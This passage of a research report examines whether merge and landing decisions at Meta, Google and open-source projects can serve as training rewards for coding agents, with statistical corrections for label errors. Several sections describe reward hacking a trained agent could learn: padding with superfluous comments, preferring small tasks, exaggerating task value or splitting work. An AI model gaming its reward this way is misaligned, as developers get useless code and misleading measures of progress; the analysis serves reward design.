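In early 2025, Meta replaced the model behind the tool. The share of suitable comments that led to an applied patch rose from 16.1% to 19.8%, while the share of displayed patches that authors applied barely changed, from 27.6% to 28.7%. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that the tool displayed a patch for 58% of suitable comments before the switch and 69% after. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing authors more patches, rather than from authors applying a larger share of the patches they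 saw.

### Google's figures

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long project to convert 32-bit identifiers to 64-bit ones. Three developers landed 595 changes, of which 74% contained code written by a language model. That figure is the model's share of the work that landed, not an acceptance rate, and the developers finished by hand whatever the model couldn't do. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of migrations, but it is an experience report without comparisons to other methods.

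Google first tested Passerine, an agent that fixes bugs, on bugs that engineers had already fixed, so those results aren't landing rates either. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs. For 73 of the 100 bugs reported by automated tools, at least one patch passed the tests, and for 43 at least one patch was equivalent to the engineers' fix. For the 78 bugs reported by people, the numbers were 20 and 14. These counts draw on all 20 attempts, so an engineer who saw one random attempt per bug would see a correct patch less often.

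Google has since deployed Passerine, according to *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026). The system makes several attempts, discards any patch that an automatic reviewer rejects, and picks one from the largest group of matching patches. A person then has to approve it. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes one possible filter, in which a language model derives the desired behavior from the bug report and compares the patch with that behavior.

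The most complete funnel comes from FlowAgent, which suggests fixes when tests fail on a change that hasn't landed yet. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, give these figures for its use since October 2025:

- 2,567,829 changes had failing tests
- FlowAgent attempted to fix 781,874 of them
- it found a fix for 421,818
- it posted a fix on 295,508
- developers previewed a fix on 65,069
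- developers applied a fix on 28,554

Developers applied 44% of the fixes they previewed but only 10% of all those posted. Before the launch, three experts had judged FlowAgent's fixes correct for 67% of 195 failures. If 67% of the posted fixes were also correct, developers left at least 85% of the correct ones unused. Labeling every unused fix 0 would then mislabel most of them.

Many developers may already have been working on the problem. A quarter of developers edit their code within 7 minutes of a failure, while FlowAgent takes a median of 10 minutes to find a fix. Developers applied 38% of the fixes they previewed in the review tool and 60% of those they previewed in their code editor, perhaps because people who open the editor are more ready to make a change.

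### The rates side by side

| System and period | Numerator | Denominator | Rate | Checks before a person saw the change | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, late 2023 | 196 tests accepted | 267 reviewed, or 339 submitted | 73%, or 58% | Builds, passes five times, adds coverage; researchers screened some | None reported |
| ACH, December 2024 | 140 tests accepted | 191 reviewed | 73% | Builds, passes, catches a planted bug; researchers screened some | None reported |
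| MetaMateCR, February 2025 | Patches applied | Suitable comments, or patches shown | 19.8%, or 28.7% | Build, linters and tests, or the reviewer's approval | Possible; some reworked patches not counted |
| Engineering Agent, February to April 2025 | 405 fixes landed | 1,285 reviewed, or 1,589 published | 31.5%, or 25.5% | Static analysis, failing test, AI judge, CI | Possible, not counted |
| Google migration, published 2025 | 443 changes with AI-written code | 595 landed | 74% | Parsing, build and tests, among others | In 229 of the 443 |
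| Passerine, published 2025 | Bugs with a correct patch in 20 attempts | 100 machine-reported, or 78 human-reported | 43%, or 18% | Tests for the bug | None |
| FlowAgent, since October 2025 | 28,554 changes with a fix applied | 65,069 previewed, 295,508 posted, or 781,874 attempted | 44%, 10%, or 4% | Tests, plus filters for large, automated and outdated changes | Possible, not counted |

Readers can't use the table to rank the tools or the companies, because adding a test that already passes is a much safer change than repairing a program, and no two rows use quite the same denominator.

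Human edits are common where researchers have counted them. In Google's migration, 52% of the landed changes that began with the model's code contained human edits. *WhatsCode* (2025), about an AI system at WhatsApp, reports that engineers took over and revised the change in 40% of cases. RACER, Meta's tool for routine code changes, lands about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of its changes land without human revisions. If landing were the reward, the agent would get full credit for code that a person had partly rewritten, as with merged pull requests.

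### Landing without a human reviewer

In 2025, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that nobody at Meta can skip code review. But by May 2026, an automated system called RADAR, which can land changes without a human reviewer, had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed more than 331,000 of them (62%).

RADAR first checks whether the author or tool qualifies for automatic review. In most cases, one model then estimates the risk of a production failure and another reviews the code. The second model accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk. Some fully rule-based changes skip the second model's review because engineers have approved the rule.

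Engineers revert these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Since RADAR selects low-risk changes, we would expect lower rates even if its review added nothing. Adams and colleagues provide good evidence that RADAR can pick out safe changes, but much weaker evidence that it reviews them as well as a person would.

The larger problem with using landing as a reward is that it can now mean either that an engineer wanted the change or that a model classified it as harmless. An agent rewarded in both cases could learn to write harmless changes that nobody needs, such as superfluous comments.

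### What company data add

Companies can run randomized trials on their own reviewers. In late 2024, Meta showed MetaMateCR's patches in some reviews and not in others. Reviews with patches took 5.5% longer, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at the code because they felt obliged to check the patches. Meta then collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen and found no significant slowdown in a second trial. In both trials, code authors applied about 11% of the patches for suitable comments.

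These trials measured time, not whether reviewers made good decisions. A company could also check how consistent its reviewers are by having a random sample of changes reviewed again, much as METR did with merged patches. None of the papers reports doing this.

Companies can also learn more after a decision. They can link a landed change to a later reversal or incident, and they can ask an engineer why they rejected a fix. Open-source maintainers often give no reason for a decision and have no obligation to explain it when asked.

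Distrust of unknown submitters matters less when every submitter is a colleague or an approved tool. Trust still matters, since RADAR accepts human-written changes only from engineers with enough experience and responsibility for the code. But that rule is written down, so a developer could account for it more easily than for a maintainer's private impression.

### What remains uncertain

Reviewers may still defer to the author of a change, whether a person or a tool. Some of Meta's engineers approved the Engineering Agent's fixes with a brief comment, as they would for a simple change by a colleague, and the merge label doesn't record how carefully they reviewed them. TestGen-LLM's tests came with a statement of the coverage they added, which could also have made reviewers less critical.

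The companies also choose which tasks to give their agents. These tools mostly write tests, repair failing ones or carry out routine conversions, so we can learn little from the rates about how well agents design new features. Even within WhatsCode, acceptance ranged from 9% to 100% depending on the type of task. FlowAgent skips changes with more than 100 files or 1,000 lines, and Rondon and colleagues excluded bugs whose real fix was 150 lines or longer.

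### Is landing a training reward at either company?

In these papers, Meta and Google use landing rates to measure how well a tool works and to decide what to change. For example, Maddila, Tait and colleagues let the Engineering Agent edit test files partly to see how this would affect its landing rate. None of the papers reports that either company uses landing as a training reward.

Meta and Google report training their models mostly on examples of engineers' code. Meta trained MetaMateCR's model on 64,000 review comments, each paired with the patch an engineer wrote in response. Google's migration tool used a Gemini model fine-tuned on internal code and on tasks such as resolving review comments.

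RADAR comes closest to rewarding an agent for past decisions, although it doesn't change the model's parameters. RACER works from prewritten prompts, and RADAR can land a prompt's changes automatically only if, over the previous 60 days, the prompt had enough landed changes, few human rejections, few reversals and no production incidents.

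## How can merge labels be corrected or supplemented?

Developers who train agents on merges or landings can correct some of the errors in those labels. Each correction addresses one kind of error and assumes something about how maintainers decide. If that assumption is wrong, some corrections make the reward worse.

### Undoing constant error rates

If α and β are the same for every change, the developer can rearrange the earlier formula for P(merge) to recover the share of good changes:

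q = (P(merge) − α) / (1 − α − β)

Applying the same steps to a single merge label M, which is 1 or 0, gives a corrected reward:

R = (M − α) / (1 − α − β)

If maintainers merge 20% of bad changes (α = 0.2) and close 30% of good ones (β = 0.3), a merge earns 1.6 and a closure earns −0.4. A good change then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a bad change earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. These averages are the correct rewards, although no individual change receives exactly 1 or 0.

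Natarajan and colleagues published this kind of correction for mislabeled data in 2013, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning. The correction increases the reward's variance because it divides the variance of M by (1 − α − β)². If maintainers merge half of all changes, the standard deviation of the corrected reward is 1 when α + β = 0.5, but 5 when α + β = 0.9. In the second case, the developer needs 25 times as many outcomes for an equally precise average. When α + β = 1, the formula divides by zero and no correction can help.

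The correction also helps less with training than with averages. Subtracting the group average already removes α, leaving only the factor 1 / (1 − α − β). Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes that factor too. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. In the variant of GRPO that only subtracts the average, the correction only gives the reward more weight. Egashira and colleagues describe a related correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

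Even so, the correction helped in some experiments. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, a small Qwen model scored 65.9% on school math problems without the correction, 70.6% with it and 74.3% with error-free rewards. For programming tasks, El Mansouri and colleagues used a real scoring model that accepted 53% of wrong programs. There, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

Some of these gains may be due to chance. In one comparison, the researchers corrected the reward but kept the usual division by the standard deviation, so the correction should have had no effect. But accuracy fell 3.7 points with one scoring model and rose 0.8 points with another. Differences between runs can therefore be as large as many of the reported improvements.

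### Where α and β come from

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known error rates the main obstacle to using such corrections in practice. El Mansouri and colleagues had correct answers, so they altered numbers or planted bugs in half of them and counted the scoring model's mistakes. Merge decisions have no correct answers to check against, so the developer needs an audit in which maintainers review a random sample of merged and closed changes again, without knowing the first decision and with enough time to check the code properly. Another ordinary review, like the one behind METR's 68% approval rate, isn't enough.

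The audit's results need converting before they go into the formula. Suppose a project merges 70% of changes, and the audit finds that 80% of the merged ones and 40% of the closed ones are good. Out of 100 changes, 56 are good and merged, 14 bad and merged, 12 good and closed, and 18 bad and closed. So α, the share of bad changes that were merged, is 14/32, or 0.44, and β, the share of good changes that were closed, is 12/68, or 0.18. Using the 20% of merged changes that are bad as α would underestimate it by more than half.

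El Mansouri and colleagues also derive the sample size that guarantees a given precision. If the true value of 1 − α − β is 0.5, estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 880 good and 880 bad changes. If the true value is 0.1, it takes about 22,000 of each. The guarantee is cautious, so a smaller audit would usually be enough. But even that could mean re-reviewing hundreds of changes, and maintainers' lack of time for review is probably one reason they made mistakes.

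*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) shows how to estimate error rates from the faulty labels themselves. If bad changes are merged at a constant rate α, no recognizable kind of change can have a merge rate below α, and a kind that is always bad has a merge rate of exactly α. The lowest merge rate in the data is therefore an upper limit on α. Likewise, the lowest closure rate is an upper limit on β, the rate at which good changes are closed. The assumption of constant rates is weak for merge labels. For example, if a project closes everything from new accounts unread, its lowest merge rate is close to zero, and the developer would wrongly conclude that its maintainers almost never merge bad code from anyone.

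### Correcting with the wrong rates

In the earlier example, the true shares of good changes were 0.5 for small changes and 0.8 for large ones, but the merge rates were 0.70 and 0.42. The formula returns the true shares exactly when it uses each size's own α and β. If it uses the overall values of about 0.39 and 0.35 instead, it returns 1.17 for small changes and 0.13 for large ones. This correction increases the undeserved lead of small changes from 0.28 to 1.04, making it almost four times as large.

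The developer would need a separate audit for each size, and for each kind of author, project or period where maintainers make different mistakes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that Natarajan's correction covers only errors that depend on the true label, not on the example.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested a case where this condition fails. They trained a Qwen model on math problems, half of which had wrong reference answers taken from the model's own earlier mistakes. A correction method by Cai and colleagues did not consistently improve results, even with the true error rates.

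The same correction did better when a scorer rejected correct answers in certain formats, raising the result from 20.4 to 31.2, according to Gupta and Joshi. It requires only the false rejection rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second model. Maintainers could similarly re-examine a random tenth of pull requests closed without merging. This would take less work than a full audit but would not detect false merges.

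### Filtering closures by reason

Many closures have little to do with the code, so a developer can keep a label of 0 only where the record shows a fault. Peralta and colleagues advise treating unexplained closures separately or excluding them when measuring how well agents perform. Their counts show how much the choice matters. The table applies the shares from their sample of closures to all 9,799 pull requests from which they drew it:

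| Closures that count as 0 | Devin's merge rate | Codex's merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 71% |
| Clear failures and unexplained closures | 68% | 75% |
| Clear failures only | 83% | 84% |

Codex's lead shrinks from 17 points to 1 under the strictest filter. The truth is probably between the last two rows, since some unexplained closures must have involved bad code.

Filtering assumes that maintainers are equally likely to explain a justified closure whatever the change looks like. If they explain why they reject small changes but close bad large ones without explanation, the filter removes most of the bad large changes from the data, and large changes look better than they are. A filter that keeps only technical failures also drops unwanted features, which are correctly labeled 0. The developer should keep those so that the agent can learn that a project may reject working code.

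### Treating closures as unlabeled

When the record gives no reason, the developer can treat a closed change as unlabeled instead of bad. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, developed a method for data in which only the positive labels are reliable. It assumes that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. For merges, this means that maintainers merge the same share c of good changes, whatever their features x, and never merge a bad one:

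P(merge | x) = c × P(good | x)

This is the earlier formula for P(merge) with α = 0 and β = 1 − c. The developer trains an ordinary merge-prediction model and estimates c as the model's average score on merged changes held out of training. That estimate is accurate only if the features clearly distinguish good changes from bad ones.

With c = 0.75, a change that the model scores at 0.6 has a 0.6 / 0.75 = 80% chance of being good. Out of 100 such changes, 80 are good and maintainers merge 60, so 20 of the 40 they close are also good. A second round of training can therefore count each of these 40 as half a good example and half a bad one.

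The method fails when maintainers merge good small changes more often than good large ones. Suppose 80% of both kinds are good, and maintainers merge 90% of the good small changes but only 50% of the good large ones. The merge rates are then 72% and 40%. Dividing both by an average c of 0.7 gives 103%, which is impossible, and 57%, so large changes still look much worse. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.5 instead would give 80% for both, but the developer would need an audit to find those numbers.

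Even when the assumption holds, dividing every score by the same c can't change which of two attempts scores higher. The method helps a developer decide how much to trust a closure, but it doesn't remove a preference the model has learned.

### Weighting for changes that reviewers skipped

Some labels are missing or uninformative because nobody examined the change. Inverse-probability weighting, a standard method in survey research, uses examined changes to represent similar ones that reviewers skipped. It weights each examined change by 1 divided by the probability that a change of its kind gets examined.

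For example, an agent submits 100 small and 100 large changes. Reviewers examine 80 of the small ones and merge 60, and they examine 20 of the large ones and merge 8. The merge rate among examined changes is 68/100, or 68%, but small changes make up 80% of those examined and only half of those submitted. To correct for this, each examined small change should count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each examined large one 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted rate is (60 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) / 200 = 57.5%, which is the merge rate if reviewers had examined every change by the same standard.

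This weighting works only if reviewers choose at random among changes of the same size. If they picked the 20 most promising large changes, the weighted rate is too high. Large weights also make the result sensitive to individual errors, since one wrong decision on a large change counts as much as four on small ones. A project could avoid having to estimate the selection probabilities by assigning its reviewers a random sample of the queue.

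Weighting can't correct for changes that an agent never attempts. If the agent never tries to redesign a file reader, the probability of seeing such a change is zero, so its weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined, and there is no outcome to weight. The same is true of projects that ban agents. The only remedy is to collect new data, for instance by assigning some hard tasks at random and requiring the agent to submit its best attempt.

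### Comparing within a project or an issue

A developer can correct for how lenient or strict each project is by subtracting the project's usual merge rate from the label, which is 1 for a merge and 0 for a closure. In a project that merges 90% of changes, a merge then gets a reward of 0.1 and a closure gets -0.9. In a project that merges 30%, the rewards are 0.7 and -0.3.

Many projects have too few pull requests for a reliable merge rate. The curated AIDev subset averages 12 per repository. A project that has merged three out of three pull requests probably won't merge every future one, so the developer can pull its rate towards the overall average. Adding ten imaginary pull requests with the average merge rate of 77% gives (3 + 7.7) / 13, or 82%.

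Subtracting a project's merge rate assumes that projects differ in leniency, not in the quality of the pull requests they receive. If a project merges 90% because its developers discard the agent's bad work before submitting it, the subtraction removes credit for good work. It also doesn't correct biases within the project.

Comparing attempts at the same issue, as GRPO does, also removes differences in difficulty between issues. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, with ten attempts at each issue and tests as the reward. Their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 39% during this stage of training.

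The choice of issues can reintroduce a preference for small changes. Golubev and colleagues kept 7,249 of 21,336 tasks, partly by excluding tasks whose solution changed more than seven files or 500 or more lines. They later removed tasks that the agent had never solved. These filters were sensible ways to get a stable signal, but they gave the agent no chance to learn from the largest tasks. A developer using merge labels would need a scoring model to judge which tasks the agent had solved.

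### Giving valuable tasks more weight

An agent that chooses its own tasks needs a different remedy, because subtracting the average reward for each type of task makes every type worth zero on average. This removes the incentive to pick easy work but gives the agent no reason to pick useful work.

The developer can instead multiply the reward for each merge by the value of the task. In the earlier example, documentation earned the agent roughly nine times as much reward as performance work in the same time. Performance work therefore earns the agent more once the developer values a performance improvement at more than about nine times a documentation change.

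The developer has to set each task's value before the agent starts, because an agent that could influence the values, for example through its description of the change, would learn to exaggerate them. The value should also be attached to the task rather than the pull request, or the agent could still multiply its reward by splitting the work. If the values are wrong, the agent will neglect the tasks the developer undervalued.

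### Combining merges with tests

Tests and maintainers notice different faults, so a developer can make passing the tests a condition and use merges to choose among the attempts that pass. Let T be 1 if the change passes and 0 if it fails, and let s be a merge-prediction model's score between 0 and 1. One possible reward is:

R = T × (0.7 + 0.3s)

A change that fails the tests gets no reward, so the agent can't make up for broken code by imitating the style of merged code. A change that passes gets between 0.7 and 1, depending on s. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, so s is still needed to distinguish patches that maintainers would accept from those they would reject.

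How much it helps to combine test results with merge decisions depends on whether tests and maintainers make independent mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's changes are good, tests pass 95% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones, and maintainers merge 70% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. Among changes that pass the tests, 76% are good. Among those that maintainers also merge, 92% are good if the mistakes are independent. But merge decisions add no information if maintainers merge whatever passes the tests, and they don't help catch a bug if maintainers overlook the same case that the tests omit, such as an empty file.

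Tests also reject correct code. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by experienced engineers found 249. Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

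According to OpenAI, many tests are too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change in a pull request. If an agent must pass such a test to earn any reward, a good alternative solution earns 0, whatever its merge score. The agent's developer could reduce this risk by requiring only tests that several different valid solutions pass, and counting the others as weaker evidence. Weak tests are a smaller problem in this scheme, because the merge score can still lower the reward of a bad change that passes.

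### How much error training tolerates

Recent experiments differ widely on how much error a reward can contain. These are some of the results:

| Error | Model and task | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped rewards for 40% of questions | Qwen, math | 72.0%, against 75.9% without errors | Gupta and Joshi |
| The model's own wrong answers used as references | Qwen, math | Loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong and 9.8 with 100% | Zhu and Kang |
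| Human mistakes in 62% of 600 reference answers | Five models, database queries | Loss of 5.7 to 12.1 points | Zhu and Kang |
| A language model predicts test results | Qwen, short Python tasks | 87.1 with a large judge and 70.4 with a small one, against 90.0 with real tests | Plesner and colleagues |

The first result suggests that training can work even when many rewards are wrong, but the next two suggest that it can't. Zhu and Kang argue that experiments with randomly flipped rewards are unrealistic, because a real scorer usually repeats the same errors. Their criticism applies to a merge-prediction model, which makes the same mistake whenever an agent writes the same kind of code. Live merge decisions also contain errors that are closer to random, such as when a pull request is closed because the reviewer was on holiday.

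How well a model tolerates wrong labels also depends on what it already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama models in math and Qwen models on graph problems did worse on new tasks once half of the training answers were wrong. Qwen models tolerated wrong answers better in math and science, where they had more relevant earlier training.

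A rising reward doesn't show that training is going well. Zhu and Kang trained a Qwen model on its own mistakes, and it received 149% more reward than the same model trained on correct answers. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama's reward rose in much the same way regardless of what share of the answers was wrong. A coding agent's merge score could likewise rise while its code gets worse.

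Egashira and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a preference for small changes, accepting any answer whose length fell within a certain range. This mostly slowed learning, because the models had difficulty hitting the range reliably. It did more harm when the range was wide or close to the answer length that correctly trained models reached anyway. A coding agent can control the size of its changes more easily than these models controlled the length of their answers, so a preference for small changes could do more harm.

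They also tested replacing the faulty scorer with a correct one at regular intervals, which doesn't require knowing the error rates. When the errors had only made learning level off, using the correct scorer in one of every ten training steps was mostly enough to restore it. When the errors had made performance collapse, the models needed the correct scorer in every second step. Those models usually kept the wrongly rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct answers.

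For merges, careful reviews of the agent's newest attempts could replace the correct scorer, but this would be expensive, and nobody appears to have tried it. Gupta and Joshi found no experiments that trained agents on longer tasks with faulty rewards, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. A developer therefore can't assume that a coding agent would tolerate the same amount of error.
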